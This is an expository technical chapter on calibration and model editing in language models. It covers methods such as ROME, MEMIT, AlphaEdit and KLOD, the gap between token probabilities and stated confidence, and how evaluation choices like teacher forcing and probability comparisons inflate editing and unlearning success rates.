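The calculation about temperature applies to generated text but matters less for confidence scores. A researcher who has the logits of a few answer options can divide them by any number afterwards, because the provider's temperature limit doesn't apply and there is no risk of sampling nonsense from the rest of the vocabulary. This can correct a model that is overconfident on average.

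A probability near 1 is harder to interpret after post-training. Suppose the logit for "Canberra" is 14 above the logit for "Sydney". Twenty samples will almost certainly all name Canberra, so estimating credence from their agreement will give 1. The base model may have given Canberra an equally high probability, or it may have given it 0.7 before post-training widened the gap. If the developer has released the base model, asking it the same question would distinguish the two cases.

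Varying the prompt's wording may help when the base model isn't available. In the survey experiment, varying the option order and question phrasing reduced the distance between GPT-4o's simulated answers and the real ones from 0.46 to 0.36. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrases of a question than its base version, which was already well calibrated on single wordings. Some of a post-trained model's uncertainty may therefore show up as disagreement between its answers to different wordings, which repeated sampling from one prompt would miss.

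Post-training could make a model more consistent but less well calibrated. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly, and its stated confidence is always 0.95. If post-training raises its token confidence from 0.70 to 0.98, the gap between its stated and token confidence shrinks from 0.25 to 0.03, but its token confidence is now 0.28 too high.

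## What an edit to the weights aims at

Post-training shifts a model's probabilities on almost every prompt. Model editing changes the weights to replace one fact, or a list of facts, and is meant to leave the rest of the model as it was. Developers want this because facts go out of date and models contain mistakes, and retraining a large model to correct one fact is very expensive. Most editing methods work by making the new answer's tokens more probable, and don't directly target the model's stated confidence.

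### The editing task

Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. An example from Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, has Beyoncé as the subject, "latest album" as the relation and *Cowboy Carter* as the object. A prompt x, such as "Beyoncé's latest album is", expresses the subject and the relation, and the model should complete it with the new object o*. The simplest objective is

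loss = −log P(o* | x).

This is the pre-training loss applied to a single answer. A good edit should also carry over to other wordings of the prompt and leave unrelated facts unchanged, so most methods add terms to this loss or restrict which weights can change.

An edit request doesn't specify a credence, or how strongly the model should believe the new claim. The loss is 0.22 when the new object has a probability of 0.8, 0.05 at 0.95 and 0 at 1, so minimising it always pushes the probability towards 1. The request also lacks the information needed to justify a particular credence. Hase and colleagues point out that an edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes without a source, supporting evidence or surrounding conversation. How strongly a person believed this claim would depend on who made it.

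### ROME, step by step

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), which edits one fact at a time. ROME is no longer a leading method, but several later methods build on its formula.

The first step is to choose a layer, which Meng and colleagues did with a method called causal tracing. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded the network's internal vectors. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the subject's embeddings, which made "Seattle" less probable. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one recorded vector, to measure how much of the lost probability returned. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the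 subject's name recovered 8.7 percentage points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs from several consecutive layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers supply facts about a subject as the network processes the end of its name.

ROME edits the second matrix, W, in one of these blocks. It treats W as a memory that receives a vector k, the key, and returns Wk, the value. To find the key for Beyoncé, the researcher runs the model on texts that end in her name and records the vector that enters W at the last token of the name. Earlier tokens affect this vector, so ROME averages it over about 50 short random openings to get the key k*.

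The next step is to find a value v* that would make the model give the new answer. The weights stay fixed here. The researcher replaces the block's output at the last token of the name with a trial vector v and adjusts v by gradient descent to minimise

L(v) = average of −log P(o* | opening + prompt) + KL divergence for "Beyoncé is a".

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares the model's predictions after "Beyoncé is a" with and without the trial vector, so that the edit changes what the model predicts about her latest album without changing what kind of thing it predicts she is.

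The last step is to find new weights Ŵ that return v* for the key k* and change the values of all other stored keys as little as possible. Let K be a matrix with the stored keys as its columns, and let C = KKᵀ. Minimising the squared error on the stored keys, under the condition that Ŵk* = v*, gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ for some vector Λ. Multiplying by the inverse of C and using the condition to find Λ yields

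Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The change is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector and a row vector. No one can list the keys that pre-training stored, so the researchers estimated C from Wikipedia text.

In a small example, each key has two numbers and each value has one. Let W = (2, 1), and let the stored keys be (3, 0) and (0, 1), with values 6 and 1. The key for the edit is k* = (1, 1), for which W now gives 3 and should give 6. C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, so C⁻¹k* = (1/9, 1), Λ = 3 / (10/9) = 2.7, and the change to W is (0.3, 2.7). The new weights (2.3, 3.7) give 6 for k*, but the stored values become 6.9 and 3.7, a total squared error of 8.1. Splitting the change equally as (1.5, 1.5) would also give 6 for k*, but with a squared error of 22.5. ROME puts most of the change where the stored keys are small, but in this example it can't avoid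 changing their values.

Only v* specifies how firmly the model should give the new answer, because the formula for the weights contains no probability. The first term of L(v) is lowest when the new answer has probability 1. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the probability of the new object exceeded that of the true one by 97.9 percentage points on average, so the new object's probability must have averaged at least 0.979. Before editing, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.27 on the facts used for causal tracing. Those were different prompts, but ROME seems to make the model assign far more probability to an inserted falsehood than it did to a typical fact it answered correctly.

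### Relatives of ROME

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to thousands of facts at once with a method called MEMIT. It spreads the change over several layers, six of them in the model GPT-J. In each layer, let K₁ hold the keys of the new facts and R the differences between the wanted and current values. The change to the weights is then

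Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where C₀ plays the role of C, multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old facts count. Whereas ROME requires the new value exactly, MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new facts. With C₀ = C in the tiny example, the output for k* rises from 3 to about 4.6 instead of 6. The final probability of a new answer is therefore a compromise that no one chose directly.

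Repeated edits add up. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), applied MEMIT edits to GPT-J one after another and found that they increasingly affected other facts, as ROME edits also did. AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), addresses this by allowing only changes that have no effect on a sample of stored keys. It multiplies the change by a projection matrix P, chosen so that ΔP times any of those keys is zero:

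ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits and I is the identity matrix. In the tiny example no such change exists, because the two stored keys already cover both dimensions. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, and AlphaEdit treats those that 100,000 Wikipedia facts barely use as free. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys. In a 2026 replication, Suresh and Hariharan found that performance held up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000.

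Low-rank fine-tuning, often called LoRA, also adds a low-rank matrix to the weights, but finds it by gradient descent. Training keeps the original matrix fixed and adjusts two thin matrices whose product is the added matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA doesn't require a key, a value, or a theory about where the model stores the fact. The simple loss −log P(o* | x) has no term that protects other facts, although the low rank limits what can change.

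### What newer methods optimise

Some methods from 2026 keep gradient descent but change the loss. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) starts from the fact that training can lower −log P(o* | x) either by raising the logit of the new answer or by lowering the logits of other tokens, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them. In the earlier example, Canberra had a probability of 0.71 and Melbourne 0.04. If an edit meant to make "Sydney" the capital of Australia raises Sydney to 0.85, the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.15 goes mostly to Canberra or mostly to Melbourne. Jeong and colleagues argue that unintended shifts in other tokens' probabilities build up over many edits and damage other facts.

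Their loss has three parts:

loss = L(odds) + λ₁ L(non-target) + λ₂ L(prefix).

- L(odds) pushes up the probability of each token in the new answer until it reaches a threshold α, set to 0.85 in the main experiments. Above the threshold this part is zero.
- L(non-target) removes the new answer's token from the distribution, rescales the rest to sum to 1, and penalises any difference from the model before the edit. Canberra and Melbourne should then keep their old ratio of about 20 to 1, which gives them about 0.143 and 0.007 when Sydney has 0.85.
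- L(prefix) keeps the full next-token distribution unchanged at the earlier positions in the prompt.

The researchers applied 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and measured how well the model preserved its predictions on unrelated prompts. The score was 44.8% with the full loss, 9.2% without the non-target part and 2.0% with the threshold alone, compared with 1.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the benefit therefore came from preserving the other probabilities. Raising α to nearly 1 increased the score on reworded prompts from 47.4% to 62.4%, but lowered the score on unrelated prompts to 19.5%.

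The threshold α looks like a way to set a credence, but it works only as a minimum for each token. If a title has two tokens, both can stop at 0.85 and give the title a probability of only 0.72. If a title's probability is already too high, L(odds) can't lower it. To aim at a chosen credence c, a researcher could use

loss = −c log P(o* | x) − (1 − c) log(1 − P(o* | x)),

which is lowest when the probability equals c.

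Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, designed a method called GLIME for edits that keep arriving over time. It adds two terms to the simple loss −log P(o* | x). One repeats some earlier edits so that the model does not forget them. The other uses pairs of replies, a preferred one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, to the same prompt u:

L(pref) = −log σ(log P(y⁺ | u) − log P(y⁻ | u)).

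This has the same form as the RankAlign loss, but it compares whole replies. The pairs of replies come from a general dataset and are unrelated to the edited facts. They are meant to keep the model's ordinary replies good as edits accumulate, and they don't teach it how confident to sound about a new fact. GLIME also removes from each update the part that lies along directions important for earlier edits.

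A preference term could serve that purpose, with a suitably hedged answer as y⁺ and an overconfident one as y⁻, but GLIME does not do this. KLOD's loss covers the prompt and the new answer, so it does not directly constrain any comment about certainty that follows. For the edited fact, both methods still target the probability of the answer.

Hase and colleagues doubt that this kind of training revises a belief. A few gradient steps on "Beyoncé's latest album is" look much like ordinary next-token prediction. Pre-training uses a fixed body of text and post-training a fixed set of human labels, so neither requires a model to learn how to take in new information about the world. But Hase and colleagues also cite a finding by Krasheninnikov and colleagues that models sometimes learn more from training data that has proved more informative. Models may therefore already have some ability to weigh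 evidence, even if current editing methods weren't designed to use it.

### One belief in two forms

Suppose a model believes with 80% credence that Beyoncé's last album is *Cowboy Carter*. Hase and colleagues observe that it could express this by giving the title a probability of 0.8, or by giving a probability of 1 to the sentence "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". The first channel is output probabilities and the second is output semantics, and they argue that an edit might change the wrong one.

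The chain rule shows why:

P(title and hedge | x) = P(title | x) × P(hedge | x, title).

Suppose new evidence justifies a credence of 95%. A standard edit would raise the first factor, the title's probability, to 0.95. It has no target for the second factor, so after the title the model may still write "I am 80% sure of it", or anything else. A researcher could instead train the whole hedged sentence toward a probability of 1. But the sentence's probability is the product of the two factors and can't exceed either, so the title's probability would also have to reach 1. Someone who read only the title's probability would then think the model was certain.

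The error grows as the intended credence falls. If a researcher wants the model to have a credence of 60% and edits it to always answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 60% sure of it", the stated confidence is right, but the title's probability is 1, which is 0.4 too high.

The next table shows four possible states after an edit meant to raise the credence from 80% to 95%.

| Title probability | Stated confidence | A user would conclude | A probability reader would conclude |
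|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.95) | High ("95% sure") | The edit worked | The edit worked |
| High (0.95) | Moderate ("80% sure") | The credence is still 80% | The edit worked |
| Moderate (0.80) | High ("95% sure") | The edit worked | The credence is still 80% |
| Moderate (0.80) | Moderate ("80% sure") | The edit had no effect | The edit had no effect |

The user here reads one reply that names *Cowboy Carter*. In the third state, a user who asked many times under plain sampling would get a different reply about one time in five and might doubt the stated 95%.

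The first state can also arise by accident. Many chat models, such as Gemma 3 4B, state high confidence on almost every question. If such a model sounds certain both before and after the edit, raising the title's probability makes the two channels agree even though the edit had no effect on the words. An edit to a moderate credence would be a better test. If the target is 60% and the model still writes "certainly", the two channels disagree.

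### Which channel to edit

One reply is to choose by convention which channel to edit. A developer whose users read only text could edit the stated confidence, while one whose software ranks answers by probability could edit the probabilities. This is practical, and fine as long as everyone uses the same channel. Hase and colleagues reject it as a general solution because the chosen channel may not be where the model expresses its credence, in which case the edit would change how the model reports a belief without changing the belief.

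Stating a moderate credence in words is also more practical than expressing it through token probabilities. If a model is 60% confident in an album title and samples from token probabilities that match, 40% of its replies will name another album or avoid the question. Most users would probably prefer to get the best guess every time, along with an honest "60% sure". It is then reasonable for the model to give the title a probability near 1, but that probability shouldn't be read as a credence of 1.

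Another reply is to edit both channels. The chain rule allows this, because the title can have a probability of 0.95 while "I am 95% sure" is nearly certain to follow it. One possible loss adds −log P("95% sure" | x, title) to the loss given above for a chosen credence c. The researcher would have to supply the credence, which standard edit requests lack, and cover other wordings of the same belief, such as "It's Cowboy Carter".

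Editing both channels guarantees agreement only on the trained text. A model could memorise "95% sure" for one prompt and still give a different number when asked later how confident it is. The two channels also share weights, so training one could disturb the other, as happened with RankAlign. A researcher would have to measure both channels again after the edit, on prompts not used in training.

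Hase and colleagues see no way to confirm the idea that models express uncertainty through token probabilities after pre-training and through words after post-training. Post-training does encourage models to put uncertainty into words, or to leave it out, and it can make their token probabilities less well calibrated. But no one has an independent record of what a model knows, so researchers can't check whether either channel reports the model's uncertainty correctly. They therefore can't first find out which channel a model uses and then edit that one.

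Later evidence bears on this only indirectly. Nakkiran and colleagues' calibration results fit the idea, but a model can faithfully report a badly calibrated belief. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B mostly does not come from the answer's token probabilities, so an edit that raises a title's probability may not raise the stated confidence. It could if the changed weights also affect the separate signal behind that confidence.

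Behaviour can partly substitute for the missing record, since a belief should influence what a model does. So far, though, behaviour hasn't shown whether stated claims or token probabilities better reflect what a model believes. In the abstention studies by Kumaran and his colleagues, both stated and token confidence helped predict when a model would withhold an answer. Choosing between the two may therefore be too simple, because a model could draw on both to different degrees in different tasks.

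None of these studies edited a fact and then measured the model's token probabilities, stated confidence and behaviour together. To do this, researchers would edit the weights to raise the title's probability from 0.80 to 0.95, then ask the model in a new prompt how sure it is and offer it bets on the album. If its stated confidence and bets both changed to match, the edit would probably have changed something that all three measures depend on. If only the title's probability changed, the edit would have altered which words the model tends to produce, but there would be no sign that its credence had changed.

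## Judging an edit by probabilities or by generated text

After an editing method changes a model's weights, researchers must check whether the model now makes the new claim. The usual tests compute probabilities for answers that the researchers supply, without having the model write a reply. A model can therefore do well on these tests without ever making the claim in its own text.

### The probability criterion

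The most common test counts an edit as successful if the new object o* is more probable than the old object o after the prompt x:

P(o* | x) > P(o | x).

Suppose an edit is meant to make a model name Sydney as the capital of Australia. Given the prompt "Australia's capital is", the edited model assigns a probability of 0.02 to "Sydney", 0.01 to "Canberra" and 0.5 to "home", as the start of "home to Parliament House". The edit passes a test that compares the probabilities of the two cities, because 0.02 is more than 0.01. But the model writes "home" every time with greedy decoding, and with plain sampling it continues with "Sydney" in one reply out of fifty on average.

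The comparison ignores how much probability the two objects have together, so an edit can also pass by damaging the model. If the damage leaves both objects with tiny, more or less random probabilities, each will be the more probable one about half the time, so the broken model would score near 50%.

For answers of several tokens, researchers compare the average log-probability per token, which has the same weakness as length-normalised likelihood. A new answer with a predictable ending, such as "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", can score higher than the old answer even when the model is far more likely to write the old one.

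*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) scored the same edits by probability and by generated text. For the generation score, the model wrote up to 50 tokens, and an edit succeeded only if the new object appeared in them and the old one did not. The test used 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight changes, scored 51.5% by probability and 1.8% by generation. IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights, scored 68.8% by probability and 0.4% by generation.

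MEND's 51.5% seems to come from a broken model. Judged by probabilities, MEND also scored 49.3% on reworded prompts and 50.1% on facts that should have stayed the same. Judged by generated text, it scored only 1.3% on those unchanged facts, so the model had nearly stopped giving correct answers of any kind. IKE scored 37.7% on that last measure, so its failure probably has a different cause.

MEMIT, however, reached 90.9% on the stricter test with the same model. The stricter test also counts some correct replies as failures. After one edit, the model wrote that Guillaume Durand is pope and "the bishop of Rome". This counted as a failure because the old object was "bishop", although every pope is the bishop of Rome. Another such reply gave an actor's mother tongue as Dutch, the new object, and added that he understands French, the old one. Other failures were real, such as a reply that placed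 Melilla in Europe and then called it the northernmost city in Africa.

### Teacher forcing

When a dataset has no old answer to compare with, researchers often use teacher forcing, as in pre-training. They report the share of positions where the model's most probable next token is the correct one.

Suppose an edit is meant to make a model answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and that each name is one token. For the first token of the answer, the edited model gives "Albert" a probability of 0.5 and "Wilhelm" 0.4.

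| Position | Earlier tokens, teacher forcing | Model's choice | Earlier tokens, free generation | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Albert | none | Albert |
| 2 | Wilhelm | Conrad | Albert | Einstein |
| 3 | Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen | Albert Einstein | end of reply |

The model scores 2/3 under teacher forcing, but in free generation it answers "Albert Einstein", which is wrong. Teacher forcing replaced the model's first wrong token with the correct one before the mistake could affect the rest of the answer, and "Röntgen" is easy to predict after "Wilhelm Conrad" even for a model that doesn't connect him with the prize.

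If the model's choice is correct at every position under teacher forcing, greedy decoding will produce the same tokens, because the model then feeds itself the correct ones. Teacher forcing can therefore inflate a score only through answers that are partly right. It does not measure anything the model writes after the last token of the target.

Teacher forcing is still the right way to compute the probability of a fixed answer. If "Wilhelm" has a probability of 0.4, and "Conrad" and "Röntgen" have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95 after the correct preceding names, the whole answer has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.34. Plain sampling will produce it in about a third of replies. The mistake is treating the share of matching positions as the rate of correct answers.

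### From 96% to 39%

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such choices matter. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing question sets, and edited models one fact at a time to correct the models' wrong answers. They tested six methods: MEND, ROME, MEMIT, a form of fine-tuning called FT-M, and GRACE and WISE, which store edits outside the original weights. The models were Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, though MEND did not work with Llama 3 8B.

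Under the usual editing evaluation, the methods averaged about 96%. When the edited models answered questions in the normal way, the average was 38.5% for Llama 2 and 38.9% across all three models. Scores on two standard editing datasets also dropped sharply, to 43.8% and 55.7%, so the questions themselves were not the main cause of the drop.

The two evaluations differ in four respects. The editing evaluation uses the bare question, teacher forcing, an answer cut to the length of the target, and the share of matching tokens as the score. The realistic one adds an instruction to answer the question, lets the model continue from its own tokens, waits until the model ends its answer, and has GPT-4o mini judge the result. Yang and colleagues varied these settings separately on Llama 3 with 3,000 of the questions. Their results can be arranged so that each row changes one more setting (all figures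 are percentages):

| Evaluation | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing evaluation | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| With an instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 | 80.5 |
| And the model's own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| And a judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 | 54.5 |
| And a natural end | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 34.4 |

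In this order, the instruction lowers the score by 17 points, free generation by 19, the judge by 7 and the natural end by 20. These shares change with the order. Without the instruction, free generation lowers the score by only 4 points and the judge by 2.5, but waiting for a natural end lowers it by 61. This makes sense because, after the bare question, the edited model usually produces the whole target correctly, so teacher forcing raises the score little, but the model then fails to stop. Yang and colleagues are therefore right that teacher forcing and the cut at the target length both inflate scores, but how much each does so depends on the prompt.

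The text after the target was often repetition, such as Röntgen's name three times, and in other cases it was irrelevant or false, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The judge's instructions give a repeated correct answer as an example of an incorrect answer. This standard is reasonable for a product people will use, but a model that gives Röntgen's name three times has still made the claim. The 38.5% is therefore somewhat lower than the rate at which the edited models asserted the new fact.

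GRACE and WISE fall furthest, to 1.2% and 21.6% on Llama 2 and to less than 13% on the other two models. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to wrong text after a correct answer. Their breakdown supports that for WISE, which loses much of its score when the model has to end the answer itself. GRACE has usually failed before that point. It keeps a table of edits and applies one only when a vector inside the network is close to a stored key. An instruction before the question changes the vector, so the edit probably no longer applies. The need for a close match would also explain why GRACE never changed an unrelated answer in these tests.

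In practice a developer would make many edits to the same model. After 1,000 consecutive edits, the average score on QAEdit was 9.3%, or about 2.8% without FT-M, which scored 40.5%. But FT-M had badly damaged the models, which answered between 0.4% and 20.4% of unrelated questions correctly. Making the edits in batches helped MEMIT, although no method reached 30% on Llama 3 at any batch size. The study did not include AlphaEdit or the 2026 methods designed for long series of edits.

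In Park and colleagues' study, MEMIT scored 90.9%, also after 1,000 edits, which were made in one batch. The two results are hard to compare because that study used sentences to complete instead of questions, and its rule allowed errors after the answer as long as the old object didn't appear.

### What comes before the prompt

Adding an instruction changes the context only mildly. A conversation can change it more, because the earlier text may be about the fact that the edit replaced. Suppose an edit makes a model complete "Tim Cook, who works for" with "Amazon". If the user has just asked who is in charge of developing the iPhone, the model may go back to "Apple".

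Park and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called CHED. For each edited fact, they searched the Wikidata database for names connected with the subject, the old object or the new object. They then had GPT-4o mini write a short sentence around each name, and put that sentence before the prompt. These are the percentages of successful edits on Llama 3, judged by the strict rule for generated text. CoRE is their own method, a version of MEMIT that penalises differences between the network's internal vectors across contexts.

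| Sentence before the prompt | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Mentions something related to the subject | 82.2 | 89.0 |
| Mentions something related to the new object | 88.0 | 93.2 |
| Mentions something related to the old object | 72.7 | 83.1 |
| Mentions the old object itself | 46.4 | 55.4 |

In a shorter test of ten tokens, sentences related to the old object reduced editing success more when they came from the user. MEMIT's success fell from 86.5% to 73.9%. Random sentences reduced success less, so the effect depends on the sentence's content as well as its presence.

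These results limit what a researcher can conclude from a probability measured after the bare prompt. An answer's probability is specific to the text in which it is measured, as Kim and Kang found for token confidence. An edit may raise the probability of "Amazon" to 0.98 after one prompt but leave "Apple" more likely in the conversations where the question comes up.

### Asking the opposite question

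A model that believes the new claim should also reject its negation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine methods related to ROME and MEMIT with 2,000 edits on each of four datasets. One edit changes a French actress's mother tongue from French to English. The researchers then gave the model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and checked whether it still answered "English". They scored the results both by exact match and by the probability criterion. For MEMIT on Llama 3, three of the datasets gave these percentages:

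| Dataset | "is", exact match | "is not", exact match | "is", probability | "is not", probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 99.6 | 91.4 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 99.3 | 92.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 94.6 | 80.3 |

High figures in the "is not" columns are bad because they mean the model's output contradicts the fact it was just taught. On Wiki-CounterFact, the result depends on whether the edit is judged by generated text or by probabilities. The model rarely completed the negated sentence with the new object, but in most cases it gave the new object a higher probability than the old one.

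The probability figures are also hard to interpret because the comparison leaves out the unedited model. Before the edit, "is not English" is true and "is not French" is false, so a model that handled negation perfectly would prefer "English" after "is not" even without the edit. The exact-match figures are better evidence, since a model has many other ways to complete a negated sentence.

A reversed version of the test gives even stronger evidence. The researchers edited the model on "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" and then asked for her mother language. In 81.5% of cases on Multi-CounterFact, the model edited with MEMIT answered with the negated object, which in this example is "English". This supports Liu and colleagues' hypothesis that such edits mostly tie a name to a word and make little use of the words in between. They compare this with adversarial attacks,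 in which tiny changes to a picture make a classifier mislabel it.

They also asked the models whether the new claims were true or false. For MEMIT on Multi-CounterFact, the new object scored 98.2% as a completion on Llama 3, but the model called only 64.6% of the statements true. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 93.4% and 37.3%. The researchers left out statements that a model had called true both before and after the edit, so the lower figures are close to the share of verdicts that the edit changed. In these cases the edit created a generator-validator gap, so either answer alone would misrepresent what the model now claims.

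### Facts that should stay the same

Researchers also check whether an edit leaves other facts undisturbed, a property they call locality or specificity. Much of the same team examined these checks in a later study, *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). One common check compares the model's answers with the dataset's correct ones. Another applies the probability criterion in reverse. If an edit moves one person from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, "Illinois" should remain more probable than "Massachusetts" for a colleague.

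The first check assumes that the model knew the correct answers before the edit. But on 2,000 questions from the ZsRE dataset, the unedited Llama 3 8B agreed with the dataset's answers only 33% of the time, according to a judge model. Under teacher forcing, its token accuracy was nearly the same on the questions where it agreed (40.6%) as on those where it did not (37.6%), so most of the score must come from tokens that are easy to guess from the rest of the answer.

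The researchers propose to compare the edited model with its earlier self. At the end of each unrelated question, they measure the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after the edit. They also measure how many of the k most probable tokens are the same. To test the measures, they weakened the term in MEMIT's formula that protects other facts by a factor of 10,000:

| Measure on unrelated ZsRE questions | Strong protection | Weak protection |
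|---|---|---|
| Tokens correct under teacher forcing | 39.4% | 42.9% |
| KL divergence | 0.046 | 1.032 |
| Same most probable token as before | 82.6% | 29.4% |

The usual score rose slightly while the distributions changed a great deal. The new measures also show differences between methods that score about the same on the old ones. On Multi-CounterFact, AlphaEdit scored 87.2% and MEMIT 87.7% on the reversed probability test. But the most probable token stayed the same on 71.2% of unrelated questions after editing with AlphaEdit, compared with 76.8% for MEMIT. AlphaEdit's lower figure is consistent with its protecting only a sample of stored facts.

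The best argument for judging edits by probabilities is that they can reveal changes that generated text doesn't show. Suppose an edit about another country lowers "Canberra" from 0.98 to 0.55 and moves the difference to "Sydney". Greedy decoding still gives the same answer, and one generated reply probably won't show the change. But the KL divergence is about 0.50, and the next edit may change the answer. Probabilities can also reveal that an edit is partly working. If an edit meant to produce "Sydney" raises it from 0.02 to 0.45 and "Canberra" stays ahead, the generated answer is unchanged, although most of the needed shift in probability has happened.

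The new measures use only the first token of the reply, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. In a chat model that token is often just an opener, so the 29.4% is not evidence that the edits changed the other 70.6% of answers.

No common standard has emerged from these criticisms. The 2026 study still scores edited facts with the measures that AlphaEdit's researchers used, which compare the new object with the old one wherever the dataset supplies both. Of the other three studies, one uses a judge model, one searches the text for the two objects, and one requires an exact match. Success rates from these studies therefore can't be compared with one another.

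### Edits that remove a claim

Researchers use the term "unlearning" for edits meant to stop a model from making a claim at all, for example because the claim contains someone's private address. If the model still gives the address with probability 0.02, a test with greedy decoding can miss the failure completely, but users who sample replies will see the address in about one of every fifty replies.

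The probability that at least one of n independent replies contains the claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each reply has probability p = 0.02 of containing the claim, a tester has a 0.33 chance of seeing it at least once in 20 replies and a 0.87 chance in 100. A 95% chance requires 149 replies. If none of 100 replies contains the claim, p could still be as high as about 0.03, at 95% confidence.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) developed this idea in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. They sample many replies and calculate high-probability bounds on the model's whole output distribution. In their experiments, unlearning appeared to work under greedy decoding when it had not. They also propose a training loss that controls the entropy of the output, and a temperature that adapts to the model's certainty. Both make sampled replies less varied,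 so greedy decoding represents them better. Reisizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how likely material a model was meant to forget is to reappear within k samples. They found that nearly all the existing methods they tested leaked under ordinary sampling, even where they appeared to succeed under greedy decoding.

If the tester knows the exact wording of a claim, computing its probability with teacher forcing takes much less compute than sampling, but it leaves out other wordings of the claim. Sampling includes other wordings but will usually miss very rare ones.

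Greedy decoding can also hide the old claim after an ordinary edit. If the edited model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3, greedy decoding always names Sydney, but about three in ten sampled replies still name Canberra.

### What a complete test would report

A complete test would give the intended credence, then measure probabilities and generated text on the same prompts, before and after the edit. The results for one fact might look like this, with invented numbers and an intended credence of 0.95 in Sydney:

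| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Sydney" and "Canberra", bare question | 0.26 and 0.71 | 0.95 and 0.03 |
| Sampled replies that name only Sydney, only Canberra, or neither or both | 25%, 70%, 5% | 85%, 8%, 7% |
| The same, after a sentence about Parliament House | 15%, 81%, 4% | 45%, 48%, 7% |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the capital is Sydney, and if it is Canberra | 0.40 and 0.95 | 0.70 and 0.80 |
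| Average stated confidence when the answer is Sydney | 60% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions with a new most probable first token | – | 9% |
| Unrelated questions with a new answer in generated text | – | 2% |

The first row alone would suggest that the edit worked exactly as intended. In the other rows, the model often reverts to Canberra when the context points to it, answers yes for both cities, and its stated confidence in Sydney barely rises. None of the four editing studies measured stated confidence, so the fifth row would be a new measurement.

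Each reply should run until the model ends it, and the judge should record repetition separately from wrong claims. The report should also give the sampling settings, the number of replies, and the number of other edits in the model, since an edit that works alone may stop working after a thousand more are made.

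## Whether the rest of the model follows an edit

Suppose an edit makes a model complete "Ana Ruiz studied at" with a school of architecture instead of a law school. If the edit has changed the model's belief about where she studied, some of its other probabilities should change. "Architect" should become a more likely completion of "Ana Ruiz works as", and "lawyer" a less likely one. The coherence norm also requires "True" to become more probable after the new claim and less probable after its negation. The probabilities for her birthplace should hardly change.

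### Why researchers built an artificial world

With real facts, it is often unclear how much the related probabilities should change. Hase and colleagues give the example of telling a model that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate. This should affect the probability that the animal is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. Other edits leave several possibilities open. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are from the same country, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else.

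The right response also depends on what the model believed before. Suppose every raven a person has seen is black, and only one object in the world is left to check. If it turns out to be a green apple, the person can be certain that all ravens are black. If billions of objects are left, the apple is almost no evidence. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had taken such background beliefs into account, so they created an artificial world in which they could calculate the correct probabilities and trained a model from scratch on text about it.

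The text consists of short formal sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture", with names and relations from Wikidata. The ten relations form five pairs in which one affects the other, such as education and occupation, or birthplace and citizenship.

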